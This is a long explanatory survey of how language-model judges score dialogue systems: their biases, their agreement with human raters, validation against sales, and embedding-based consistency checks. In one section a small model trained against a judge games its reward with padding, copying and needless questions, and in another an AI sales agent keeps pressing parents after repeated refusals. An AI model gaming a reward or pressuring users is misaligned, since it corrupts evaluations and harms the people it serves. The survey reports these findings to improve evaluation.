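Formatting affected all five of Soumik's judges more than position did, and four of them more than length did. Given the same content in plain prose and in markdown with features such as headings and bullet points, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the markdown version by 0.76 on the scale from −1 to 1, and Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.68. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at 0.10. Formatting can make a text easier to read, so Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in at least 73% of the same pairs.

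JudgeBiasBench also tests the effect of identity statements by putting a sentence such as "I am a woman" in front of the better response. When the sentence stated a race, o4-mini changed 25.5% of its correct verdicts. Prejudice could explain this, but so could the oddness of a chatbot opening its answer with a statement about its race, and the benchmark has no neutral prefix to separate the two. The other study used the software-engineer note as a neutral comparison, and its 2026 judges reacted no more strongly to the identity notes than to that one.

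Judges may also favour their own output, a tendency called self-preference. It is hard to measure because a strong model's responses may really be better. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to separate self-preference from real differences in quality. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. All ten then scored every selection from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made it. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly.

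The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge severity and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The average effect was also not significant in a statistical model that included all ten judges and let the effect vary between them, though individual judges differed a lot. However, none of the language models wrote any text. A chatbot's reply has a recognisable style, and a judge might favour a style like its own, so this result doesn't rule out self-preference in dialogue.

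In a second experiment, the prompt described a selection either as the judge's own or as another language model's. The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points compared with the other label, whether or not it was true. When the judges scored research proposals, the effect was smaller and varied by criterion. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

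### How cues distort a random arm

If the random replies come from human conversations, the gap between the arms also reflects the difference in who wrote the replies. This difference can widen the gap or hide it, depending on the judge and the design. Both cases below use invented figures.

A companion chatbot writes replies of about 40 words, and the random arm consists of film subtitles of about six words. The judge rewards length, as Llama 3.3 does in Soumik's test, so the difference in length widens the gap between the two arms' scores. To measure how much, the researcher adds a third arm of shuffled chatbot replies, which are as long as the originals.

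| Arm | Fits the conversation | Writer | Mean relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's replies | Yes | Chatbot | 4.2 |
| Chatbot's replies, shuffled | No | Chatbot | 2.4 |
| Film subtitles | Almost never | Screenwriters | 1.5 |

The chatbot scores 2.7 points higher than the subtitles. Of this gap, 4.2 − 2.4 = 1.8 points come from how well its replies fit the conversation. The other 0.9 points separate the shuffled replies from the subtitles. Both are irrelevant to the conversation, so these points must come from length, style or some other difference between the writers. The control should therefore be the shuffled replies, which give a gap of 1.8 points.

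Another chatbot writes five candidate replies and selects one. The random arm is a same-context design, but the researcher draws its replies from a collection of people's answers to the same messages, so the two arms differ in who wrote the replies as well as how they were chosen. When invited to the coast with the user's sister, one person wrote, "Sure, what time's the train?" The chatbot's selected reply is "Oh, how absolutely wonderful!! I'd love to come! Is she still off shellfish?" The judge marks this reply down for its gushing tone.

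| Arm | Writer | Mean quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected candidate | Chatbot | 3.8 |
| Random reply to the same message | People | 3.8 |
| Random candidate from the same five | Chatbot | 3.4 |

Selection adds 0.4 points, but the difference between the writers subtracts 0.4, so the gap is zero when the human replies are the control. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that selection is useless or that the judge's scores don't reflect its benefit. Drawing the random reply from the five candidates the chatbot wrote for that message avoids this problem.

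Even a perfect judge's scores would hide the benefit of selection if the people in the random arm write better than the chatbot. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, a language model and professional scriptwriters supplied replies for the same 23 turns of a negotiation exercise. In 20 of those turns, fewer than half of the participants preferred the model's reply. An automatic judge also favoured the human replies.

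Sometimes the replies in different arms have to come from different writers, for example because nobody saved the chatbot's unused candidates. A third model can then rewrite all the replies in one style, as Chae and colleagues did with their research proposals. People should check that the rewriting has not changed the content.

Statistical corrections are another option. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate and remove the part of a judge's preference that comes from length. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) uses human preferences to correct a judge's confidence within groups of comparisons, such as those where one response is longer or comes from the judge's own model family. But if every randomly chosen subtitle has fewer than ten words and every chatbot reply has more than thirty, the lengths don't overlap,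 so a regression cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of relevance. The researcher then needs a different random arm.

The judge's prompt can also reveal who wrote each reply. If it calls one reply "your response" and another "a response from another model", the label effect that Chae and colleagues measured would amount to about 0.29 points on a five-point scale, nearly three times the 0.10 gap in the earlier same-context example.

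## Comparison with human ratings and real outcomes

Even after researchers remove the effects of length and style, a model judge may disagree with people about what makes a good reply. To check the judge's scores, researchers have people rate the same conversations, or test whether high-scoring conversations led to the result the system was built to produce. In dialogue studies, agreement between model judges and people ranges from slightly better than chance to about the level of agreement between two people.

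### Low agreement on open questions

*Simple Agents, Biased Judges* (Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the lowest agreement between language-model judges and people. Six language models wrote casual group chats among three invented people, on ten topics such as hobbies, recipes and planning a heist. Eight graduate students compared the chats two at a time and chose the better one or declared a tie. Three language-model judges did the same. Cohen's kappa between judge and human over 319 comparisons was 0.113 for Llama 3.3, 0.140 for GPT-5.2 and 0.175 for Gemini 3 Flash. It was 0.29 between people and 0.68 between judges. Six models and ten topics make only 150 different pairs of chats, so the 319 comparisons probably include about two human votes per pair.

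Ties account for part of the disagreement between the judges and people. People declared a tie in about 21% of comparisons, and the judges almost never did, although their prompt allowed it. Raw agreement, with ties included, was 46% to 49%. Excluding the human ties, the judges picked the same winner as people in roughly 58% to 62% of cases, a little better than the 50% expected by chance.

The judges also strongly favoured GPT-5.1, whose chats won between 86% and 100% of their comparisons, depending on the judge. When people judged, they won 44%, about the same as three other models, though that figure is lower partly because a tie doesn't count as a win. To test whether style was the reason, Samanta and colleagues replaced one of three Llama characters with GPT-5.1. On all ten topics, two judges preferred the mixed chat to the all-Llama chat, and an all-GPT-5.1 chat to the mixed one. People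 showed no clear preference, but the percentages suggest that each comparison had only 20 to 25 votes.

Another test resembles a random-selection control. A program shuffled the lines of each GPT-5.1 chat, so that answers no longer followed questions, and the judges compared the result with an intact chat by Qwen 3 30B, the model people liked least. Both judges preferred the shuffled chat on all ten topics. A preference for one model's writing can therefore outweigh a broken conversation. Because the two chats came from different models, the judges may have detected the broken order and still preferred GPT-5.1's writing. Comparing each shuffled chat with its own original would test whether they detected it.

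Samanta, Shohan and colleagues note in *Style over Substance*, a related 2026 workshop paper, that such judges can detect extreme topic drift. A response picked at random from another dialogue is about as extreme as topic drift gets, so these judges would probably pass the random-selection control, even though they agree with people only slightly more often than chance.

Agreement can also be low for conversations between two people. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* compared Claude Opus 4.5's scores with human annotations of 50 samples from DailyDialog. The correlation was 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style, even after extensive prompt tuning. It was above 0.5 for two narrower criteria, similarity in meaning to the real next line and completeness of information. With 50 samples, the 95% confidence interval around 0.34 runs from about 0.07 to 0.56, so the narrower criteria may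 not be easier to judge.

### High agreement on narrow questions

*PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants on 138 practical tasks. In one, a user wants to know whether to pay off a mortgage early and gives the interest rate as 3.95%, but the contract implies 4.35%. The judge's prompt includes a reference solution that identifies the contradiction and gives the correct calculations, so the judge doesn't have to work them out.

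*MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests voice assistants that serve several people at once. For example, a parent asks the assistant to order a birthday present and keep it secret from their daughter, who later asks about the parcel. The judge decides separately whether the reply meets each of a few specific requirements. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses an even narrower criterion, whether a chatbot's response contains one particular violation.

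| Study | What people and the judge rated | Sample | Judge | Judge and people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samanta and colleagues | Which group chat is better | 319 comparisons | Three judges | κ = 0.11 to 0.18 | κ = 0.29 |
| *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* | Intentionality and style | 50 samples | Claude Opus 4.5 | r = 0.34 and 0.35 | – |
| Lv and colleagues | Four criteria, with a reference solution | 60 conversations | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | weighted κ = 0.79 | weighted κ = 0.81 |
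| Xiong and colleagues | Pass or fail on specific requirements | 869 labels | DeepSeek V4 Pro | κ = 0.63 | κ = 0.56 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Whether a response commits a given violation | 180 labels | Claude Opus 4.6 | κ = 0.71 | κ = 0.76 |

Two of these comparisons are biased in the judge's favour. Lv and colleagues compare the judge with the average of three experts, which is less noisy than one expert's rating, but they measure human agreement between pairs of individual experts. Their weighted kappa also counts ratings that are close but not equal as partial agreement. In MSI-Bench, the annotators saw the judge's written evidence before they labelled a response, which may have made their labels more like the judge's.

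### What separates the two groups

The most likely explanation is the question itself. Anyone can check in the transcript whether a reply gave away the birthday present, but which group chat is more enjoyable depends partly on the reader. The number of speakers is not what prevents agreement, since MSI-Bench also has several. *MultiTalk* (2026), another benchmark of group speech, found even higher agreement, with rank correlations of at least 0.84 between people and its better judge, Gemma-4-31B, on 100 samples.

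*A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), which describes a simulated patient for medical students to practise on, found that agreement between model judges and people varied with what they scored. On 67 dialogues scored with an exam checklist, GPT-4o-mini and people had an intraclass correlation of 0.41. This statistic measures how closely the scores themselves match. It was 0.85 for exam tasks that involved only the patient and no documents. For naturalness, which people and a model judge rated on 12 dialogues, the correlation was 0.08.

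But the people hardly agreed with one another about naturalness either, with an intraclass correlation of 0.13. A judge's correlation with a set of ratings can't be expected to exceed the square root of their reliability. If one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.131, the average of two people's ratings has

2 × 0.131 / (1 + 0.131) = 0.23

and even a perfect judge would reach only about √0.23 = 0.48. A low correlation is therefore hard to interpret without the agreement between people. In the group chats people also disagreed a lot, but the judges agreed with them even less, so differences in taste can't be the whole explanation.

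A short, specific rubric does not guarantee that a model will agree with human raters. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) evaluates a chatbot that helps students with questions about policy. GPT-5.4 scored the chatbot's answers from 0 to 2, with three scored examples and the source passages in its prompt. Its weighted kappa with human raters was 0.40 for whether the passages supported the answer and 0.14 for whether the answer was correct. The model's and the raters' average scores for support differed by only 0.035, so a model and human raters can give nearly the same average score and still disagree about many individual answers.

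Judges can also agree with people on broad criteria. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) compared a judge's ratings with people's on 360 conversations between users and coding agents. Weighted kappa was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence. When people rated two systems significantly differently, the judge ranked them in the same order every time for naturalness and 84.3% of the time for coherence. The conversations came from 12 combinations of model and agent, and agreement is easier when quality varies widely.

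The choice of samples can change the correlation between human and judge scores. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people rated 300 samples of model behaviour, chosen to include low, middle and high judge scores. For guardedness, the correlation between the models' average human and judge scores was 0.78 when the judge's averages came from these samples and 0.63 when they came from all 2,500. On individual samples, the correlation ranged from 0.60 for guardedness to 0.14 for deference, which is harder to recognise in a text.

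Results in PersonaForge suggest that the detailed rubric does not explain all of the agreement. When Lv and colleagues removed the reference solutions and task-specific criteria, the new scores still correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. Perhaps the tasks have answers that are clearly good or clearly bad.

### Selecting a judge with human ratings

Some researchers try several judges and keep the one that agrees best with people. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) chose GPT-5.4 this way, which had an overall correlation of 0.76 with human ratings. But the best correlation any candidate reached was 0.80 on the "empower" criterion and 0.60 on "explicit", so a judge with a good overall correlation may be much weaker on the criterion a study is about.

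*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* also chose its judge this way. In one negotiation exercise, 38 people rated replies by scriptwriters and by a language model. Of four judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed best with the human ratings of overall quality, with a correlation of 0.52. But the correlation was 0.63 for the scriptwriters' replies and −0.001 for the model's replies, which are the kind that most evaluations need to score. Putting six rated examples in the prompt raised the overall correlation to 0.66.

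For pairwise comparison, the study ran the judge 50 times on each pair and calculated how often it chose the model's reply. This share correlated at 0.66 with the share of people who chose that reply. There were only 23 pairs, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.33 to 0.84.

The study then applied both methods to three new scenarios. No people rated those scenarios, so we don't know whether the judge also agrees with people on them. Even for the negotiation exercise, 0.66 is probably too high, because the study used the same ratings to choose the scoring method and to measure its accuracy. Having people rate one of the new scenarios would have addressed both problems.

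### Errors that judges miss

In *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2025), language professionals checked 600 chatbot conversations in six languages for eight kinds of problem and rated each conversation's overall quality. The best language-model judges' overall ratings correlated with the human ratings at about 0.45 to 0.47, but a correlation doesn't show which errors a judge misses.

In one conversation, a book editor asks whether the chatbot has recent data on religious trends. The chatbot calls the trend interesting and asks whether she has seen any figures. The human annotator gave the chatbot 3.5 out of 5, marking it down for not answering the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it a 5 and praised it for addressing her questions.

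Mendonça and colleagues measured detection with F1, which is high only if a judge finds most of the problems and most of its alarms are correct. They calculated it separately for finding a problem and for recognising that there is none. Suppose 8 of 100 conversations lack empathy, and a judge flags two, one of them wrongly. It finds one problem and misses seven, so its F1 for problems is

2 × 1 / (2 × 1 + 1 + 7) = 0.20

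It correctly passes 91 conversations, so its F1 for conversations without the problem is 182 / 190 = 0.96. The weakest judges in MEDAL had similar results for both empathy and common sense. Even the best judges had an F1 below 0.4 for finding problems with empathy, common sense or relevance, while people did much better.

All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But GPT-4.1 helped choose the conversations by flagging likely problems, so the test probably contains too few of the problems that language models overlook.

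### Replies with several defensible ratings

People and judges can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a user writes that their flight home has been cancelled, and a chatbot replies, "At least you get another night by the sea!" This is empathetic if the rubric counts cheering someone up, but not if it requires the reply to acknowledge the frustration. A careful rater might accept either "yes" or "no" but has to pick one.

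*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how such forced choices can rank judges in the wrong order. In an invented example with 100 replies, only one answer is defensible for 80 of them, and both answers are defensible for the other 20. When people have to choose, they happen to answer "no" to all 20.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
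| Correct on the 80 clear replies | 72 | 80 |
| Answer on the 20 ambiguous replies | No | Yes |
| Matches people's forced choices | 92 | 80 |
| Gives a defensible answer | 92 | 100 |

Judge A looks better by the usual measure, although Judge B never gives an answer that a careful person would reject.

Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, asking each for a single answer and for every answer it considered reasonable. The judges resolved ambiguity very differently. When a judge chose the negative answer about a summary's fluency, the estimated chance that it would also accept the positive answer ranged from 0.10 to 0.53, depending on the judge. On a task about toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by agreement with people's single answers, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the measure was whether a judge would filter out the same comments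 as people, Mistral Small ranked first and Claude did 30% worse than it.

However, people in the original datasets had given only single answers, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people would accept a second one. They tried the range of values they had estimated for the judges. Their results show that a reordering this large is possible, but not how common it is.

For yes-or-no questions, a clearly defined "maybe" solves the problem, because the acceptable answers can only be yes, no or both. A five-point scale has 31 possible sets of acceptable scores, so it's easier to let raters mark every score they would accept. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of answer for only 100 items worked almost as well as collecting them for all items. An extra option helps only if the judge uses it, and the judges of the group chats almost never chose a tie.

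### Sales as a test of the scores

Human ratings are opinions, even when they come from the participants themselves, as in CANDOR's survey. A business can also check what users did afterwards. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a Chinese matchmaking platform where parents look for partners for their adult children. The study sampled 60 conversations between parents and human sales agents, 25 of which had led to a purchase. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on seven criteria.

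| Criterion | Rank correlation with purchase | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the parent needs | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Pacing | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Empathy | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Product accuracy | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Handling objections | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Brand consistency | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Memory of the conversation | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Weighted total | 0.27 | 0.56 |

Only the first two criteria remained statistically significant after correction for seven tests. Pacing, or judging when to press on and when to wait, still predicted purchases after Chen and colleagues controlled for conversation length. The total score predicted purchases less well than either of the two criteria alone, because it included scores that had little to do with the outcome.

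With about 60 conversations, the 95% interval for the correlation between memory scores and sales runs from roughly −0.24 to 0.27, so a modest link is still possible. Chen and colleagues argue that memory doesn't matter for these sales and that the judge is not at fault. But no people scored the same conversations, so the judge may have measured memory badly. It is also uncertain whether good pacing leads to sales, since a parent who already wants to buy makes any agent look well paced.

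An earlier pilot gave a misleading result, mostly because it mixed human and AI agents. Among its 14 conversations, the three that ended in a deal had lower average scores than the other 11. Human agents handled all three, while an AI agent that scored well on memory but closed no deals handled ten of the other 11.

The AI agent often kept selling after the parent had refused. In six of ten conversations, the parent turned down the offer at least three times. This failure was hard to see in single replies. At 50 points in successful human conversations, the AI agent's next reply won 19 comparisons with the human agent's, lost 19 and tied 12. A judge that scores one reply at a time could easily miss the failure, and so could a random-selection control made of single replies.

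A purchase is also an imperfect measure of quality. In half of a set of 30 successful conversations, trust fell after payment, and human agents routinely pressured parents by claiming scarcity. A judge tuned to predict purchases might learn to reward that pressure.

### Training against a judge

A judge that agrees reasonably well with people can stop agreeing with them once a system learns to maximise its scores. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, learned to predict the next line of everyday conversations. A second copy of the model judged each prediction, awarding up to one point for similarity to the real line and one for completeness. The researchers had chosen these criteria because they agreed best with human annotations.

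During training, the average reward rose to about 1.8 out of 2 when the model reasoned before replying, and to 1.4 when it did not. Two annotators then compared 100 replies from each model with the lines people had said, without knowing which was which. The untrained model had a win rate of 36.5%, and a model trained directly on the human lines had a win rate of 47.25%. Neither version trained against the judge won any comparisons.

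The judge-trained models had learned several tricks:

- writing very long replies
- repeating details of the conversation back to the other speaker
- asking unnecessary questions
- offering several possible replies in brackets
- copying recent lines word for word

The completeness criterion helps explain some of the tricks. It measures whether the reply includes the information in the real line and does not penalize additions, so a reply that covers many possibilities is more likely to score high. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some tricks, but new ones appeared. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, but the researchers did not train against that judge, so other tricks might have worked on it.

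The annotations used to choose the criteria came from ordinary replies, but training produced replies quite unlike them. A team that trains a model against a judge therefore needs new human ratings of the model's output as training proceeds. A control that picks random replies from other dialogues would help little, because the tricks the model learns in training keep its replies on topic.

### What human labels and a random arm each add

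Human labels cover the replies a study is about, including mediocre ones. Comparing them with a judge's scores can show that the judge overlooks a lack of empathy, favours one model's style, or follows a rubric that rewards something readers don't care about. A random arm contains few examples of such problems. The labels can also explain why a judge's scores differ only slightly between selected and random candidates.

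A random-selection control is more useful when human raters disagree. In the virtual-patient study, naturalness ratings were too inconsistent to validate any judge. But a reply taken from another conversation usually doesn't fit the current one, regardless of raters' tastes, so a judge of relevance should still score it lower.

The random arm can also expose a judge whose scores match human ratings for the wrong reason. If the longer replies in a test set are also the more helpful ones, a judge that only measures length would agree fairly well with human ratings, but it would fail a shuffled control.

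Researchers can combine human ratings with the random-selection control by mixing random replies into the set that people rate. If people rate the random replies 2.5 points below the system's and the judge rates them only 1 point below, the judge is too lenient towards irrelevant replies.

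## Embedding-based measures of consistency

Human ratings take time to collect, so some researchers check a judge against a second automatic measure. A common choice is an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers. It needs no rubric and costs much less to run than a language-model judge. But it measures how similar two texts are, not whether they are consistent.

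### Cosine similarity

An embedding model learns to give similar lists of numbers to texts that people use in similar ways. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. The cosine similarity of embeddings a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

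Suppose the invitation "Want to come to the coast on Saturday?" has the embedding (4, 3), and the reply "I'd love to. Which train?" has (3, 4). Their dot product is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24 and both have length 5, so their cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The cosine depends only on direction, so it would be the same if the reply's embedding were (6, 8). A cosine of 1 means that two embeddings point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions.

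An irrelevant reply, "The blue one fits, but the sleeves are too long," might have the embedding (5, 0). Its cosine similarity with the invitation is 20/25 = 0.80, which looks high for a reply unrelated to the coast.

### Three kinds of consistency

Researchers use the word "consistency" for at least three things, and each requires comparing different texts.

| Kind of consistency | Texts to compare | Example of a failure |
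|---|---|---|
| Fit with the persona | The reply and the persona text | A vegetarian character orders steak |
| Fit with earlier turns | The reply and the speaker's own earlier lines | A character who said he was an only child mentions his sister |
| Likeness across repeated generations | Several replies by one system to the same message | Asked ten times where the character grew up, the system names four towns |

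A system can do well on one kind of consistency and badly on another. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, a small Llama model played people with assigned personas in casual conversations. A judge found 99% of the model's lines consistent with its own earlier lines, but only 62% consistent with the assigned persona.

In *Robusto-2*, Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues (2026) measured how similar a model's answers were when it was asked the same question repeatedly. Ten drivers in Lima, ten in New York and ten vision-language models answered questions about short dashcam videos. Each model answered every question 20 times, and its repeated answers were far more alike than answers from different models. This measure compares answers only with each other, so a model with a vegetarian persona would still score well if it claimed to love steak every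 time.

### Why a raw cosine needs a random baseline

Suppose a researcher compares each of 200 replies with the persona text of the character who spoke it, and the average cosine similarity is 0.71. The researcher then shuffles the persona texts, so that each reply is paired with another character's persona, and the average is still 0.62. Only the difference, 0.71 − 0.62 = 0.09, called the lift, depends on matching each reply with the right persona.

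Unrelated texts can score well above zero because many embedding models place all texts within a fairly narrow range of directions. Replies and persona texts also share features such as everyday words and sentences beginning with "I". The embeddings in the two-number example also have a limited range of directions. None of their numbers is negative, so no cosine between them can be below 0.

Whether a lift of 0.09 is large depends on how much the cosines vary. If they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 for both matched and random pairs, a matched pair outscores a random pair about 90% of the time (an AUC of 0.90). With a standard deviation of 0.15, the AUC is only 0.66.

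Raw cosines can also mislead a researcher who compares systems or embedding models. The figures below are invented.

| | Matched pairs | Random pairs | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, first embedding model | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| System B, first embedding model | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| System A, second embedding model | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

System B has a higher raw cosine than system A but a smaller lift. System B's replies may contain many chatty remarks about the speaker, which would bring them closer to every persona. The second embedding model gives lower cosines throughout but a larger lift. A fixed rule such as "anything above 0.6 is consistent" would accept the average random pair with the first model and reject the average matched pair with the second.

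The lift also depends on how the random pairs are chosen. If half the characters are pirates and half are office workers, shuffling all the personas together produces a large lift just from the difference in setting. Shuffling within each setting is a harder test of whether the replies fit individual characters.

### Contradiction

Cosine similarity between embeddings may miss a contradiction, such as when a persona text says "I never eat meat" and the character says "I love steak." Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the first representing the topic of eating meat and the second the speaker's attitude to it. If the persona text is (4, −1) and the reply is (4, 1), the attitudes are opposite, but the cosine is (16 − 1)/17 = 0.88 because the topic makes up most of both embeddings.

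Real embeddings don't represent attitude as a single number, but a sentence's topic often affects its embedding more than the word "never" does. Subtracting a random baseline doesn't fix this. Against the baseline of 0.62, this contradiction would have a lift of 0.26 and would look like an unusually good fit.

In *RFCLLM*, Chen, Goldwasser and Nita-Rotaru (2026) report a real case of this kind. They asked eight language models about the rules of 16 internet protocols, such as which state a connection must have been in before a certain event. They marked the answers both by accepting those whose cosine similarity to the reference answer was above 0.6 and by asking Llama 3.3 70B whether the two were equivalent. When the reference was "Connected" and a model answered "Disconnected", the cosine method accepted the answer and Llama rejected it.

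The cosine method also made the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct answer that worded "Request token from AS" more fully and spelled out "AS" as "Authorization Server". The balance between the two errors depended on the question, as the results for GPT-5.2's answers show.

| Question | Accepted by cosine | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| What happens next? | 55% | 65% |
| What condition causes this change of state? | 29% | 42% |
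| Which state came before? | 63% | 52% |

The differences went in the same directions for all eight models. Cosine similarity missed correct conditions because they can be worded in many ways, and it accepted wrong state names because they are short and often similar. A higher threshold would reject more of the wrong states, but also more of the correct paraphrases.

These errors can change a comparison between models. On the question about conditions, cosine similarity gave both GPT-5.2 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini 29%, while the judge put GPT-5.2 ahead by 11 points. For a fourth task, listing all the paths between two states, Chen and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. None closely matched the results of two language-model judges, so they used only the judges. They also checked 50 judgments themselves and agreed with 98% of them, though open conversations are harder to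 judge.

In *Robusto-2*, Cespedes and colleagues say that cosine similarity is low both when two answers are about different things and when they make opposite claims about the same thing, so it can't tell the two cases apart. In the protocol study, by contrast, an opposite answer scored high.

The wording probably explains the difference. "Connected" and "Disconnected" are nearly the same word and appear in the same kinds of text. Two drivers who contradict each other might say "Turning right" and "Moving forward in the middle lane", which share few words. Cespedes and colleagues also give their point as a reason for adding a judge, not as a measured result. The steak example is closer to the protocol case, because both its sentences are about the speaker and meat. In either case, you can't tell from cosine similarity alone whether two texts contradict each other.

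The judge in *Robusto-2* first decides whether two answers can be compared. "It's turning" and "It's a blue car" can't, because one is about movement and the other about appearance. If the answers are comparable, the judge then rates their agreement from −2 for a direct contradiction to 2 for the same conclusion. These two steps separate the two cases that cosine doesn't distinguish, but the judge is far from perfect. On 73 pairs labelled by one person, its kappa was 0.39 for the first step and 0.58 for the second.

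*Robusto-2* also uses embeddings in a way that depends less on wording. For each person or model, it computes the cosines between the embeddings of that respondent's answers to different questions, then correlates these patterns between respondents. If two respondents each gave similar answers about clips 3 and 7 but a different answer about clip 9, their patterns match even if they used different words. However, this method can't detect opposite views, because someone who answers "safe" whenever another person answers "unsafe", and vice versa, would produce nearly the same pattern.

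### Retrieval and authorship tests

Some studies use embeddings in a task with a known right answer, which gives the results a clear baseline. *EVAL4SIM* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a search program a persona description and has it find that character's conversation among randomly chosen ones. The score is 1 if the right conversation ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

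Guessing would score 0.75 on average with one wrong conversation in the pool and less than 0.01 with 1,000. The researchers first tested PersonaChat, which contains conversations between people who were each given a short persona to play. The search scored close to 1 in the smallest pools and roughly 0.35 with 1,000 wrong conversations, so the PersonaChat conversations contained clear traces of the personas. The search averaged 0.51 across pool sizes when it used only the character's own lines, compared with 0.38 when it used both speakers' lines.

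A character who keeps saying "As a teacher, I..." is easy to find but doesn't talk like a person, so Bao and colleagues don't treat a higher search score as better. They measure how closely each simulator's scores follow the human scores as the pool grows, where 1 is a perfect match. Gemma 3 12B reached 0.983, and Synthetic-Persona-Chat, an older synthetic dataset, reached 0.811.

Retrieval, like plain cosine similarity, can miss contradictions. A search using a vegetarian's persona might well return a conversation in which the character praises steak, if few other conversations mention meat. *EVAL4SIM* therefore also uses a classifier that labels two sentences as compatible, contradictory or neither. The classifier compares each line with the persona and, separately, with the speaker's previous five lines. In the human conversations, it found contradictions in 0.6% of the comparisons with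 the persona and 1.7% of those with earlier lines. The rates for simulated conversations were similar or lower.

The third test measures whether a character has a recognisable writing style. A program counts sequences of four typed characters in two texts, computes the cosine between the counts, and uses it to predict whether the same character wrote both. Half of the pairs come from the same character. The test failed even on the human conversations, where its AUC was 0.442, slightly worse than guessing. For Gemma 3 1B the AUC was 0.071, so texts by different characters nearly always looked more alike than texts by the same one.

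For most of the simulators, the test's other accuracy figures are almost exactly what a program would get by always answering "same character". A simulator can therefore come close to the human result on this test without giving its characters distinct voices.

### Testing the embedding model first

Hsu, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation*, tested their embedding models before using them as judges. They worked with recordings of speech. Each test item has an opening, a correct continuation, and an incorrect one in which something changes abruptly, such as the speaker's voice or the sound of the room. An embedding model passes an item if

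cos(opening, correct) > cos(opening, incorrect)

The researchers accepted an embedding model as a judge only if it passed at least as many items as people did. For changes of speaker, the best model was right every time, while people were right 91.5% of the time. For one kind of change in background noise, the best model was right 86.5% of the time and people 83.1%.

The researchers then had speech-generating systems continue the same openings, and checked whether each continuation was closer to the correct or the incorrect version. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of the systems, compared with 0.62 for the usual measure, which is based on the probability a system assigns to each recording. The advantage was smaller for rank correlation (0.70 against 0.65).

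Passing the test did not guarantee good results. For room sound, the embedding model passed every item, but its ranking of seven systems matched the human ranking less closely than the usual measure's ranking did (0.43 against 0.71, on a stricter type of rank correlation). With so few systems, the difference could be due to chance.

These embedding models represent sound rather than meaning, but the same test would work for text. For the persona "I never eat meat," the correct reply could be "Just the lentil soup for me," and the incorrect one "I love steak." To pass, an embedding model would have to give the correct reply a higher cosine similarity to the persona in enough such pairs. If the incorrect replies came from random conversations instead, a pass would show only that the model can detect a change of topic.

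### Judges in place of similarity

Several persona studies use a judge because similarity can miss subtle contradictions. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas* measures three things with a judge:

- whether each line fits the persona
- whether each line fits every earlier line by the same speaker
- whether questions about the persona get the same answers from the conversation as from the persona text

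The judge compares the new line with each earlier line separately, and a single contradiction gives the new line a score of 0. An average would be much less sensitive, because a new line that contradicted one of 20 earlier lines would still score 0.95.

The judge agreed with people on persona fit in 75% of cases for casual conversations, 90% for lessons and 88% for mental-health conversations. Pairs of people agreed with each other in 71% to 75% of cases. But in casual conversations, the judge's verdicts on the question-and-answer measure matched people's only half the time, which is chance level for a yes-or-no decision.

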